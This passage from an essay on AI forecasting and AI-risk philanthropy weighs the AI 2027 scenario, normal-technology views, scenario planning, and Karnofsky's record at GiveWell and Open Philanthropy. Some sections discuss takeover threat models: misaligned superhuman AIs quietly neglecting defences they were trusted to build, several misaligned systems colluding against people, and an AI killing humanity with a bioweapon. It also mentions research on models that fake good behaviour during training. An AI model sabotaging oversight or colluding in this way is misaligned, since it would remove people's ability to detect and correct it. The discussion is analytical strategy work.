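| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters' median date for the olympiad gold was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. AI systems reached the standard in July 2025, three years after the forecasts. Anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 was likely to miss all four questions, so the misses are closer to one large mistake than to four independent ones.

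The institute found the same tendency in 2026, when it reported that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert on its current panel was substantially underestimating progress. Older evidence is also discouraging. Convergence Analysis, an AI strategy research organisation, cites an analysis of a 2019 tournament on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, in which forecasts of quantities narrowly beat chance. On yes-or-no questions about AI, the site had a Brier score (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome) of 0.207, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50 percent.

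Panels don't always underestimate AI progress, though. In a survey about AI progress in 2025, forecasters expected a SWE-bench Verified score of 88 percent by the end of the year, and the best system reached 81. They also expected the leading companies to earn about half as much as they did. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* advises forecasters as a group not to change their views much in response to the overshoot. It also notes that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores. Someone can still expect rapid benchmark progress and think human-level AI is far off if they consider benchmarks a poor guide to it.

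The survey and the scenario were both too optimistic about the same benchmark in the same year, and both underestimated revenue. The tournament's forecasters answered before ChatGPT appeared, so the date of a forecast may explain the pattern better than the forecaster's style of thinking. A fairer comparison is with a scenario Kokotajlo published in 2021, which anticipated $100 million training runs and American controls on chip exports. Astral Codex Ten lists some of its misses: the export controls came in 2022, not in 2024 as predicted, AI beat people at the game Diplomacy in 2022, not 2025, and the predicted surge in AI propaganda didn't happen. That is a better record than the panel's, but it is one author's, and readers remember his scenario partly because it did well.

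The record weakens the case for treating outside views as a safe default. The superforecasters gave the olympiad result a probability of about 1 in 43, a confident forecast of slow AI progress. Combining the forecasts by median, as the institute did for dates, also limited the influence of the few people who expected much faster progress, and they were closer to the truth in this case. Cluster thinking could still have produced better forecasts than the panel's if it had given some weight to trends in computing power as well as to the general record of technological forecasts.

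Sequence thinking didn't do well either. The scenario's central path was too fast by a factor of about 1.5 in its first year, a smaller error than the panel's, but the authors had allowed for progress up to five times slower or faster in 2027. A range that wide is honest and hard to prove wrong. Readers who took the central path and left out the range were the most at risk of overconfidence.

A funder who trusted the 2022 median would have started preparing for strong mathematical AI about ten years late, and no amount of money could make up for the lost time. A funder who trusted AI 2027 would have started one or two years early and spent some money on projects that weren't needed yet. This difference favours acting on the faster forecast where the early work is cheap. It is a weaker reason to make expensive or irreversible choices, such as shutting down long-term projects that would have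 produced results in the 2030s.

### The part that nobody can grade

Every graded prediction so far is about capability, money or computing power. Another reader of the grading remarked that nobody can grade the scenario's claims about alignment until something goes seriously wrong. Accurate predictions about speed give limited support to the scenario's other claims. In Carlsmith's argument, speed bears directly on the first premise, that people can build dangerously capable systems by 2070. If that premise became certain, his total would rise from 5.1 to 7.9 percent, and the product of the superforecasters' medians from about 0.2 to 0.26 percent. Faster progress may also leave people less time to correct mistakes, which would make the later premises more likely, but how much more is a matter of judgement.

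Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, focused on those later steps in his July 2025 response to AI 2027. He accepted the scenario's timeline for the sake of argument, although he expected a slower one, and questioned whether a superhuman AI could wipe people out. In the scenario, it does so cleanly with a bioweapon. Buterin argued that the same technology would give people better defences against disease, hacking and manipulation. He reasoned that if AI could cover the planet's fields with factories by 2030, the second-best AI should be able to fit buildings with sensors and air filters. He wanted more work on making the world hard to attack and less on hunting down every possible attacker, and he opposed building a single dominant AI.

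Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that reality would probably be messier than the story, which was deliberately simple and short, and that longer timelines would leave more room for defences. But he objected that if the only superhuman systems are misaligned and the government trusts them to build the defences, they can neglect whichever ones would stop them, and nobody will have clear enough evidence to object. Abram Demski added that a superhuman AI would probably find a better method than any specific one that people could prepare for. Soares and Yudkowsky also make this argument from many routes.

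Tom Davidson, another commenter, doubted that the sabotage would go unnoticed, because a company could ask human experts for their best defensive ideas and become suspicious if a good one was missing from the AI's list. Kokotajlo replied that outside experts already have ideas about how OpenAI should limit its own power, and that the company doesn't act on most of them, yet nobody can prove bad faith.

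They also disagreed about how far behind a trustworthy AI could be and still protect people. Kokotajlo thought a six-month gap was probably too large. Davidson thought it was fine, because a takeover and the defences against it both depend on physical equipment that takes years to install. Kokotajlo would have been more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader and at least one of them had an aligned system, which he considered unlikely. The first condition can be checked against the grading for 2025, which estimated the gap between the leading companies at no more than two months. That gap might widen once AI does most of the research, and similar companies may make similar mistakes. Lukas Finnveden also raised the possibility that several misaligned systems would cooperate against people and share the gains.

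This debate affects the choice between targeted and general work more than any argument about dates does. If Buterin is right, air filters, vaccines and secure software reduce the danger from AI takeover as well as from terrorists and natural pandemics, and a funder can support them without a precise threat model. If Kokotajlo is right, such work still helps against human attackers, but it matters most that the most powerful systems are trustworthy.

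### AI as a normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the essay *AI as Normal Technology* in the same month as AI 2027. By "normal" they mean that AI may change the world as much as electricity did, but will take decades to do it, because companies and institutions are slow to find uses for a new technology and reorganise around it. A sudden advance in a laboratory therefore needn't quickly give anyone more power outside it.

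They reject probabilities of AI catastrophe as a guide to policy. In a 2024 essay, they argued that a forecaster can derive a probability from similar past cases, a well-tested theory or personal judgement, and that only personal judgement is available for human extinction by AI. They don't think a government should restrict people's freedom based on numbers it can't justify to those who disagree. They recommend resilience, which means improving society's ability to cope with unpredicted harms, and they prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, if their own assumptions prove wrong. They oppose keeping powerful AI in a few hands because that concentrates power and creates single points of failure.

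This amounts to an argument for hedging, and the cluster thinker who funded programme G had no such argument. Narayanan and Kapoor choose general work deliberately, because they think the probabilities needed to pick a target don't exist.

A sequence thinker can answer that a government which declines to use a probability still acts as if it had one. Suppose a restriction costs 1 unit and would halve the chance of a disaster that costs 1,000. The restriction is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above 0.2 percent, so a government that rejects it on grounds of cost is acting as if the chance were lower. A defender of the government could reasonably reply that the halving is also a guess, and that the sum leaves out side effects on competition and openness, but the calculation can include both. The stronger defence is political, since voters may accept a government's duty to prepare for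 surprises more readily than a contested estimate of the chance of extinction.

The AI Futures Project answered in July 2025 with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group argued that AI was already spreading faster than earlier technologies, that its progress has no strict speed limit, and that people can't safely rely on controlling superhuman systems without also aligning them. It also argued against setting risks aside for being speculative.

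The dispute is narrower than the titles suggest. Later in 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and three AI 2027 authors published a joint statement in the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until it can do essentially everything people can, that AI this capable would not be normal if it arrived soon, and that it may not arrive this decade. They also agreed that alignment is unsolved, that AI systems shouldn't control critical infrastructure, that companies should be more transparent, and that governments need people who can follow what the industry is doing. They thought it would be bad if a company secretly accelerated its AI research, and that governments should watch for this.

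A funder who backs only what both groups support would fund audits, incident reporting and government expertise. These policies are good candidates for general work because they don't depend on who is right about timing. But people who agree on a measure may expect different things from it. Kokotajlo's group sees transparency as a first step towards slowing development, and his threat model implies that transparency alone won't be enough.

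### Planning for several futures

In scenario planning, the planner describes several plausible futures and checks how each strategy would do in each of them. Convergence Analysis recommends it for AI because neither experts nor forecasters have predicted the field reliably. Its essay on the method gives an example with nine futures, which combine three possible answers to how soon artificial general intelligence will arrive with three to how hard alignment will be. Considering the questions together can change which arrival time seems preferable, since an early arrival might be welcome if alignment is easy, while a late one is better if it is hard.

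The number of possible futures grows quickly as factors are added. Hua and Belfield's study of European competition law used five factors that combine into 486 futures, so they examined the factors mostly one at a time and left out the combinations. Kilian and colleagues listed 14 factors with 47 possible values in total, which make more than 15 million combinations. They asked experts how likely each value was and used a computer to find four clusters. The resulting scenarios are only as good as the experts' forecasts, so a planner who distrusts forecasts would still be relying on them.

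An ideal strategy would work in every future, but Convergence Analysis admits that most strategies work in some and fail in others, so the planner has to judge which futures are likelier. This table uses invented figures to show by how many percentage points three plans would reduce catastrophic risk. The emergency plan prepares governments to halt AI development at short notice, the institutional plan builds expertise slowly, and the general plan does some of each.

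| Plan | Powerful AI in 5 years | Powerful AI in 20 years | No powerful AI for much longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Institutional | 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| General | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |

The general plan is never the worst of the three, and its largest shortfall from the best plan in any future is 2 points, compared with 2.5 for the emergency plan and 3.5 for the institutional one. But if the two slower futures are equally likely, its expected value is never the highest. The emergency plan has the highest expected value when the chance of powerful AI in five years is above one third, and the institutional plan does when it is below. At exactly one third, all three are worth 1.5 points. Someone who picks the general plan because it does tolerably everywhere gives up some expected value for protection against an unpleasant surprise.

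The general plan has another advantage if the planner's probabilities keep changing. Suppose she had followed the scenario team's forecasts, and her probability of powerful AI within five years had gone from 45 percent in April 2025 to 25 percent in December and then up to 60 percent in November 2026. She would have switched from the emergency plan to the institutional plan and back again. If each plan needs two years of steady work before it does any good, she would have achieved nothing in that time. The general plan would have been slightly worse than the best choice at each date, but she could have finished it.

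## How GiveWell and Open Philanthropy decided about AI risk

In 2007, the year he and Elie Hassenfeld started GiveWell, Karnofsky encountered the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe. He declined to act on it for about eight years, then made AI risk a priority at Open Philanthropy in 2016. The reasons he published along the way show how a self-described cluster thinker handled a speculative argument with enormous claimed stakes.

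### The 2012 critique

By 2010 Karnofsky already thought AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed them off (GiveWell, 2010). His doubts were about the organisation asking for money, the Singularity Institute (later MIRI). In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), he explained why GiveWell would not recommend it.

As he understood the institute's argument, somebody might within 20 to 100 years build a machine vastly more intelligent than people. The machine would reshape the world to suit its goals, nobody could stop it, and almost any goals would be fatal to people unless somebody had designed them with great care. The institute therefore wanted to develop a theory of "Friendly" goals in advance.

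Karnofsky had three objections to this chain. First, he thought a theory of Friendly goals would have a more than 90 percent chance of leading to disaster even if a hundred of the world's most intelligent people had checked it, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and adjust them. Second, he thought the institute had ignored the difference between a tool and an agent. A tool such as Google Maps scores possible routes and shows the best one, and the user decides whether to drive it. An agent would carry out the plan itself. He expected that people could build even very advanced AI as a tool, which would be much safer. Third, he found the scenario too specific. He thought there was a more than 90 percent chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or close to meaningless.

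These probabilities don't rule out a donation. Suppose both are 90 percent and independent, which leaves a 1 percent chance that a theory of Friendly goals is both relevant and good enough. Suppose also that the institute has a 1 percent chance of producing the theory in time, and that the theory would then prevent extinction. The institute would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of averting extinction, or 100 microdooms, on a yearly budget of about half a million dollars. A donor who trusted a single model would consider the donation very cost-effective.

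Karnofsky gave two reasons for not doing so. He thought the institute's work, if it affected the risk at all, would probably increase it by encouraging people to build agents. He also rejected the argument that a tiny chance of success was enough when the stakes were so high, and he pointed out that the institute's leading figures rejected it too.

The rest of his case was outside views. The institute had few impressive endorsements, and the two famous supporters people mentioned to him, Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, didn't seem to share its specific views. It claimed special insight into rational thinking but had no achievements to support the claim, and it had passed up chances to test itself on easier problems. In 2009 somebody had stolen $118,803 from it, more than a fifth of that year's budget. He also warned that people estimate a project's prospects from the organisations they have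 heard of, which are mostly successful.

Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's director, generally agreed that the complaints about the organisation were either correct or ones it had not answered in its writing. In the comments he listed about twenty recent improvements, from a strategic plan to a donor database, and said that many came straight from a beginner's handbook for non-profits. When he joined as an intern in April 2011, he had felt uncomfortable asking people to donate.

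Karnofsky judged the organisation separately from the cause. He called reducing extinction risks a relatively promising area for donors, and suggested that those committed to it put their money in a fund for future grants. He also promised to read an official reply of up to 50,000 words.

### Two reasons that were really one

Four years later, Karnofsky described his thinking in more detail in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, a personal document that Open Philanthropy summarised on its blog. The document shows that his perspectives in 2012 were less independent than they looked.

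He had long thought that the lack of endorsements from relevant experts was the most important fact about the institute. He reasoned that a topic so important should have a community of experts, and that if those experts stayed silent, they probably had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to state. When he came across the distinction between tools and agents, he saw it as a likely candidate for the missing counterargument. Friends in technical jobs often found the idea intuitive, which encouraged him.

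So his main causal objection was partly a guess about why the experts were silent. The 2012 essay appears to give two separate reasons, one about how AI would work and one about what experts thought, but both would weaken if the experts turned out not to have considered the question.

Experts' silence about the argument for AI risk is informative only if they have examined it. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone thinks the argument is equally likely to be sound or flawed. Experts who had examined it would keep quiet 10 percent of the time if it was sound and 80 percent of the time if it was flawed, while experts who had never examined it would always keep quiet.

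| Chance that the experts had examined the argument | Chance that it is sound, given their silence |
|---|---|
| 90% | 19% |
| 50% | 38% |
| 10% | 48% |

Moving from the top row to the bottom one more than doubles a person's probability, even though she has learned nothing new about AI. Karnofsky made roughly this change between 2013 and 2015.

### What changed his mind

In 2013 Karnofsky moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on AI. He got the impression that their colleagues had no concrete reasons to dismiss the risks, but were uninterested in them or afraid of looking unserious. In January 2014 his team began the investigation behind GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, a short overview of the cause. In June he wrote that he suspected the field's inactivity was unjustified, but he was still checking. That month he also admitted in a GiveWell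 essay that he had at first resisted arguments about such risks.

The largest change came from *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about the dangers of machines more intelligent than people. Karnofsky had skimmed it before publication and thought it restated the institute's arguments more clearly and carefully. He would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or ridicule it. Instead it got a good deal of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a mainstream AI researcher, agreed that giving machines the right values was a problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak, and he didn't see any AI researcher use his argument about tools. A conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico in early 2015 then convinced him that the experts had no hidden counterarguments.

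He thought the book's message was very similar to what the institute had been saying for years, but he learned how experts reacted to the arguments. He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, because the issue combined technical and social questions that no branch of computer science needed to answer.

Progress in AI also influenced him, though he called it a smaller factor. The systems attracting excitement used deep learning, which trains large networks whose workings are hard to inspect, and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for results. These methods might make it easier to build an agent than a tool, and hard to see how either reached its conclusions. This table compares his main doubts in 2012 with his position in 2016.

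| Doubt in 2012 | Kind of reason | Position in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will probably be a tool | Causal argument | Tools may prove infeasible |
| Work done now will be irrelevant to future AI | Causal argument | Transformative AI may come within 20 years, so some of it may matter |
| Nobody can plan without feedback | Rule of thumb | Feedback is valuable, but some plans succeed without it |
| Few experts endorse the argument | Outside view | No group of experts had studied it |
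| The institute is badly run | Track record | It has improved |

He changed his mind about feedback partly because of history. His staff had looked at 100 claimed philanthropic successes, and he was surprised by how many were impressive and had happened roughly as their founders intended. He also noticed that research institutions such as Bell Labs had produced great value with little competition. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, had used fairly simple logic to reach moral conclusions that many people found repugnant, yet many of his positions, such as equal rights for women and decriminalising homosexual acts, now looked prescient.

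This evidence is weaker than the evidence about the experts. People remember Bentham partly because later generations came to agree with him, and nobody keeps a list of the simple, shocking arguments that turned out to be wrong. Karnofsky considered this problem and noted that many of the philanthropic successes came from a handful of the largest foundations, which makes luck a less likely explanation. He also looked for famous scientists who had been badly wrong outside their own fields and found fewer than he expected. But he did the searching himself and kept few records of it.

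### Working as intended, or late

In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), the shorter public version, Karnofsky says that he went from sceptic to advocate of AI risk work. A cluster thinker can describe this change as the method working. Karnofsky first gave a speculative argument little weight, and he gave it more because he learned that the opposing perspective was weaker than it looked, not because someone claimed that the stakes were larger.

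The delay is harder to defend. Karnofsky changed his mind because he learned that AI researchers hadn't thought much about the risks, and he could have found this out earlier by asking them. In early 2016 his team requested 35 conversations with researchers it didn't already know well and held 25 of them within a couple of months. A similar effort in 2008 or 2012 might have shown the same thing. Instead, he had discussed tools and agents with friends. He could tell from their agreement that the idea was intuitive, but not whether any expert held it.

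Karnofsky had excuses for being slow to accept the arguments about AI risk. Until 2011 GiveWell looked only for proven, cost-effective programmes, and he studied AI risk mostly in his own time. He also didn't think he had been unreasonable. As he remembered it, he had understood the arguments he was rejecting, and he changed his mind because of new observations, not because he found a logical mistake.

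How much the delay mattered depends on what Karnofsky would have funded. A donor who accepted the argument in 2010 and gave to the only organisation devoted to it would have been right about the cause, by Karnofsky's later standards, but would have funded an institute whose bookkeeping did not catch a large theft. Spending the money on bringing AI researchers into the subject instead might have started the field several years earlier.

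Karnofsky did revise his method, saying he would be less inclined to treat a lack of expert endorsement as evidence against an argument, would spend more time investigating strange ideas that could be important, and would need less evidence before concluding that such an idea had simply been neglected. He still refused to bet on ideas he hadn't investigated much. In the report's terms, he gave regression to normality less weight when choosing what to study, but kept most of that weight when choosing what to fund.

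### The bet in 2016

In May 2016 Karnofsky made the case for spending on AI risk in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. His argument depends on the concept of "transformative AI", which Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined roughly as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He put the chance of such AI within 20 years at at least 10 percent "with moderate robustness" and at least 1 percent "with high robustness".

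Karnofsky gave two lower limits for the probability, 10 percent and 1 percent, where a single-model calculation would use one figure. This applies his own distinction between an estimate and the support behind it, and lets a reader check whether the decision holds at each limit. He argued that the stakes were high enough to more than make up for a discount to 10 percent. He didn't make the same claim about 1 percent, which would have cut the expected value by another factor of ten.

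The argument itself is mostly sequence thinking. Open Philanthropy works within an expected-value framework and is interested in unlikely events with a large impact, and on that basis AI is an outlier in importance because its stakes are so much higher than those of the organisation's other causes. Karnofsky's rough impression was that a globally catastrophic accident was unlikely, once he allowed for the precautions people would take, though perhaps probable enough to matter a great deal.

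Cluster thinking had more influence on how he spent the money. He preferred work that would be useful in many scenarios to work that depended on a precise prediction, and above all he wanted more people with technical training to think about the risks. The main commitment in the first year was senior staff time, and he planned a formal review after about a year, so a mistake would be fairly easy to correct.

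Karnofsky's reservations included the fear that his views had formed in an echo chamber of close advisers and effective altruists. The 25 conversations were partly a test of this. He reported only a couple of strong sceptics, fewer than he had expected, and said that most of the researchers hadn't spent much time on the subject. But a few prominent researchers whom he suspected of being very sceptical had declined to talk. If all ten of the missing people were strong sceptics, the share would rise from 8 percent to about a third. The conversations also couldn't show whether the case for AI risk was right, because people who haven't studied a question are poor judges of it, as Karnofsky had learned over the previous three years.

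The organisation's best-known AI grant, made the next year, was much less cautious. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy wanted to influence how a leading developer handled safety. The public write-up disclosed that two OpenAI researchers advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to the sister of one of them. Outside perspectives are most useful when they come from people who aren't close to the decision, so a cluster thinker should have trusted agreement less in this case. People still dispute whether the grant made AI safer or helped to start a race. Sandboxing can limit how much one argument sways a funder's decision, but it can't limit the effects of the grant itself.

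### Worldview diversification

Open Philanthropy also had to decide how to weigh AI against its other causes. Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification*, which it published in December 2016, defines a worldview as a set of debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving. On one worldview the best use of money is proven health programmes for the world's poorest people, on another it is improving the welfare of farm animals, and on a third it is preventing global catastrophes. These worldviews differ on facts, values and how to handle uncertainty, and the differences are often hard to separate.

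In the essay, Karnofsky offers several reasons to put substantial resources behind each worldview he finds highly plausible. He first presents the opposing case, that a funder who wants to do the most good in expectation, and doesn't mind the risk of achieving nothing, could put everything behind the worldview she finds best.

- **Expected value:** if several worldviews are plausible and the returns to each diminish strongly, spreading the money can do the most good. This is the arithmetic of spreading a budget applied to causes instead of threats.
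- **Agreement:** suppose people with different values had to settle on a rule before knowing which values were common or which causes had cheap opportunities. They would probably agree to share.
- **Capacity:** a funder with staff in several fields can change direction if her favourite worldview changes, and can give useful advice to more donors.

These are real arguments for hedging, and a sequence thinker could accept the one about expected value without changing her method. Karnofsky's 2014 essay had described the practice of backing several causes and defended it mainly through cluster thinking. The fuller case came two and a half years later, when Open Philanthropy already had staff in most of these areas. The documents don't show how far the arguments led to the policy and how far they explained it afterwards.

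The policy stops a speculative argument about the far future from taking the whole budget, which protects the health programmes if the argument is wrong. It does not limit how the AI budget is divided between threat models, so a programme officer could spend all of it on one.

### Buckets

In January 2018 Karnofsky's *Update on Cause Prioritization at Open Philanthropy* described how Open Philanthropy might split its capital into "buckets", each with its own standard for comparing grants, so that a grant would compete only with others in its bucket. He expected the buckets that focus on the long-term future, which include AI, to get the largest share, probably at least half. He expected a smaller share, probably at least a tenth, to go to straightforward charity of the kind GiveWell recommends.

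Buckets spare grantmakers the hardest comparisons, such as how many vaccinations an AI safety researcher is worth, but whoever sets the sizes of the buckets still has to make them. In a list of research questions, Open Philanthropy described its way of comparing opportunities across focus areas as very "intuitive and heuristic" and hoped for better theoretical foundations. The unstated weights of cluster thinking had moved from individual grants to the sizes of the buckets, a choice that leaders seldom make and outsiders can't reproduce.

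In *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (2023), Nuño Sempere pointed out that fixed yearly budgets imply exchange rates between causes that change from year to year, so a funder could sometimes do better by all of her own standards if she divided the money differently.

| | One dollar for hens | Cost of one healthy year of human life |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | Spares 10 hen-years in a cage | $100 |
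| Year 2 | Spares 20 hen-years in a cage | $200 |

If the funder moves $1,000 from hens to health in the first year, people gain 10 healthy years and hens lose 10,000 cage-free years. If it moves $1,000 back in the second year, people lose 5 healthy years and hens gain 20,000 cage-free years. Each cause gets the same total funding over the two years, but people end up with 5 more healthy years and hens with 10,000 more cage-free years. A rigid split prevents such trades. Karnofsky's scheme allowed some exceptions, but a funder can find these trades only by comparing the causes, which the buckets were meant to avoid.

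The other criticism is that the shares don't follow from the organisation's own beliefs. Ariel Simnegar argued in 2023 that Open Philanthropy should give most of the money it spends on present-day problems to animal welfare, because published estimates of impact per dollar were much higher for animal welfare than for global health. A defender can reply that those estimates depend on speculative comparisons between the experiences of hens and people, and that a funder should limit their influence, which is sandboxing. The strength of this reply depends on the reasons for choosing one limit over another.

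Someone who accepts the astronomical stakes will think half of the budget is far too little for AI, while someone who doubts that today's work affects future AI will think it is far too much. A fixed share satisfies neither, but it stops revisions like those the AI 2027 group made from moving hundreds of millions of dollars out of health programmes and back again.

### Nearcasting

Karnofsky's writing on AI later moved towards sequence thinking. In *AI strategy nearcasting* (2022), he proposed answering strategic questions on the assumption that transformative AI arrives in a world otherwise much like today's. Nearcasters make this assumption so that they can ask what a particular company or government should do with existing methods. They don't claim that this future is the most likely one.

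For example, Karnofsky imagined a company called Magma that realises it could soon train transformative AI and has limited time before a rival does the same. He asked which training methods it should use, how it might check for deception, and what it should do with the first systems.

A nearcast resembles best-guess planning because the planner works out one scenario in detail, but she uses it to explore rather than to choose. Karnofsky had recommended sequence thinking for exploring and cluster thinking for choosing. A nearcast becomes best-guess planning only if a funder then pays for the measures that suit Magma and nothing else.

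A funder might still give the near-term scenario most of her attention. Suppose the chance of transformative AI within a few years is 20 percent, and work done now would have five times as much effect in that case, because if it arrives later, more people with better tools will be able to work on the problem. The near-term case then contributes 0.2 × 5 = 1 unit of value and the later one 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the near-term case contributes more although it is a quarter as likely. If its chance were 10 percent, it would contribute less, 0.5 units against 0.9.

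In *Success without dignity* (2023), Karnofsky used this method to dispute the idea that survival requires an extraordinary effort. The title refers to an essay in which Yudkowsky proposed, half seriously, that people should try to die with more dignity because they were going to lose. Karnofsky described a future in which the community working on AI risk hardly grows and makes no surprising discoveries. A leading company takes fairly obvious precautions, and its first systems of roughly human ability turn out to be safe enough, partly by luck. The company then uses large numbers of them to research alignment, security and the dangers of AI built by others. Karnofsky thought the chance of avoiding a takeover in this future was more than trivial, but warned that this was no reason to relax.

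The practical message of Karnofsky's essay is close to wall thinking. If the outcome could go either way even with a mediocre effort, many modest improvements each help, and nobody needs to find the one plan that works. MIRI would reply that the story relies on luck to do what MIRI's treaty is meant to do. The story also depends on every step in a chain holding, and it is as easy to imagine, and as hard to assign a probability to, as other people's disaster scenarios. It refutes the claim that survival is impossible without heroics, but it can't show how likely survival would be without them.

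### From Open Philanthropy to Coefficient Giving

Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in April 2024, according to an editor's note on his essay *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*. The Alignment Forum's *Holden Karnofsky* page says he went to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, to study the international security risks of advanced AI. He has worked at Anthropic since early 2025. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is the company's president. Her brother Dario, its chief executive, read a draft of the 2012 critique.

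In February 2025 Open Philanthropy asked for proposals on technical AI safety, with about $40 million available over five months and more if the applications were good enough. Its 21 research areas included attacks on models, tests of whether people can control a system that is trying to misbehave, and models that fake good behaviour during training. They also included ways of reading a model's internal workings, theoretical guarantees about rare failures, and new approaches to aligning superintelligence.

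An even division would have given each area about $1.9 million. The lines of research are small and most are young, so the first dollars in each probably do more than the last, which is the usual reason to spread funding. But the 21 areas hedge mostly within one family of threat models. Nearly all of them deal with systems that behave in ways their developers didn't intend, and most assume that future systems will resemble today's language models. If that family is right, the call covers many ways of dealing with the threat. Most of the 21 would help little if the main danger is a terrorist with an obedient model, or a government that uses AI to stay in power. Open Philanthropy addressed those dangers in other programmes, such as its work on policy and biosecurity, so the call alone doesn't show how broadly it hedged.

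Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Alongside the new name, it planned to raise more money from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz that had supplied nearly all its funds. It organised its work into funds that outside donors can support, including one for transformative AI. A donor who gives only to the AI fund decides for herself how to weigh worldviews instead of leaving that to Coefficient Giving, so the total that goes to AI will depend partly on how many donors do this.

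The organisation says its current AI strategy aims to give people a clearer view of what AI systems can do and what risks they pose, put technical and political safeguards in place, and make the field larger and more capable. Each aim helps against several threats. Karnofsky's programme in 2016 was similar. He wanted technical research, policy analysis and more trained people, and hoped that some of it would be useful whatever form AI took.

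The preference for general work has lasted through a change of leader, a change of name and a large increase in what AI can do. That could mean the choice was robust, as Karnofsky defined it, or that aims this broad are compatible with nearly any evidence. "More people thinking about the risks" would have seemed sensible under every forecast of the past ten years, including the mistaken ones, so its persistence is weak evidence that the choice was robust. The individual grants are a better test, because they include large, specific bets, on OpenAI among others, that could turn out badly wrong.

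### What one funder's record can show

One funder's history shows that a cluster thinker can reverse a firm opinion about a speculative cause and then spend heavily on it. A single case doesn't show how often this happens. It also doesn't show whether a different style of thinking would have done better, because nobody ran the same organisation that way.

The closest available comparison is a donor like Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who supported the Singularity Institute when Karnofsky didn't and debated tools and agents with him in 2011. Tallinn acted on the argument years earlier. But he was spending his own money, had a technical background and didn't have to justify his gifts publicly, whereas GiveWell's reputation depended on recommending charities it could defend. Any of these differences could explain the gap in timing just as well as the difference in thinking style.

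These reasons come from Karnofsky's own account, and he says that the more general his views are, the harder it is to trace why they changed. Earlier documents support parts of the account. The 2010 post shows that he took the risks seriously before he would fund anyone, and the 2014 essay shows that he had begun to doubt his resistance before *Superintelligence* appeared. The documents are less consistent about how much each reason mattered. Most of the 2012 critique is about the three objections to the institute's argument, which come first, and the missing endorsements are one item in a later list. In the 2016 account, the missing endorsements are central. Both accounts may be sincere, since people often find out which of their reasons mattered when one of them fails.

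He also mentioned that his social circle had changed. By 2016 he lived with Nick Beckstead, who had worked with Bostrom, and he knew many more effective altruists than before. He considered this a real but minor factor. People find it hard to judge such influences on themselves, and his move to San Francisco gave him both his evidence about AI researchers and his new friends.

The outcomes can't settle the matter yet either. In 2016, Karnofsky estimated that transformative AI had at least a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2036. If it arrives by then, the estimate will look cautious, and if it doesn't, the estimate will still have been reasonable. Survival wouldn't show that the grants worked. People might survive because the funded research prevented a disaster, because the threat was never real, or because of the sort of luck Karnofsky described in 2023, and a funder deciding what to do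 next would have trouble telling these apart.
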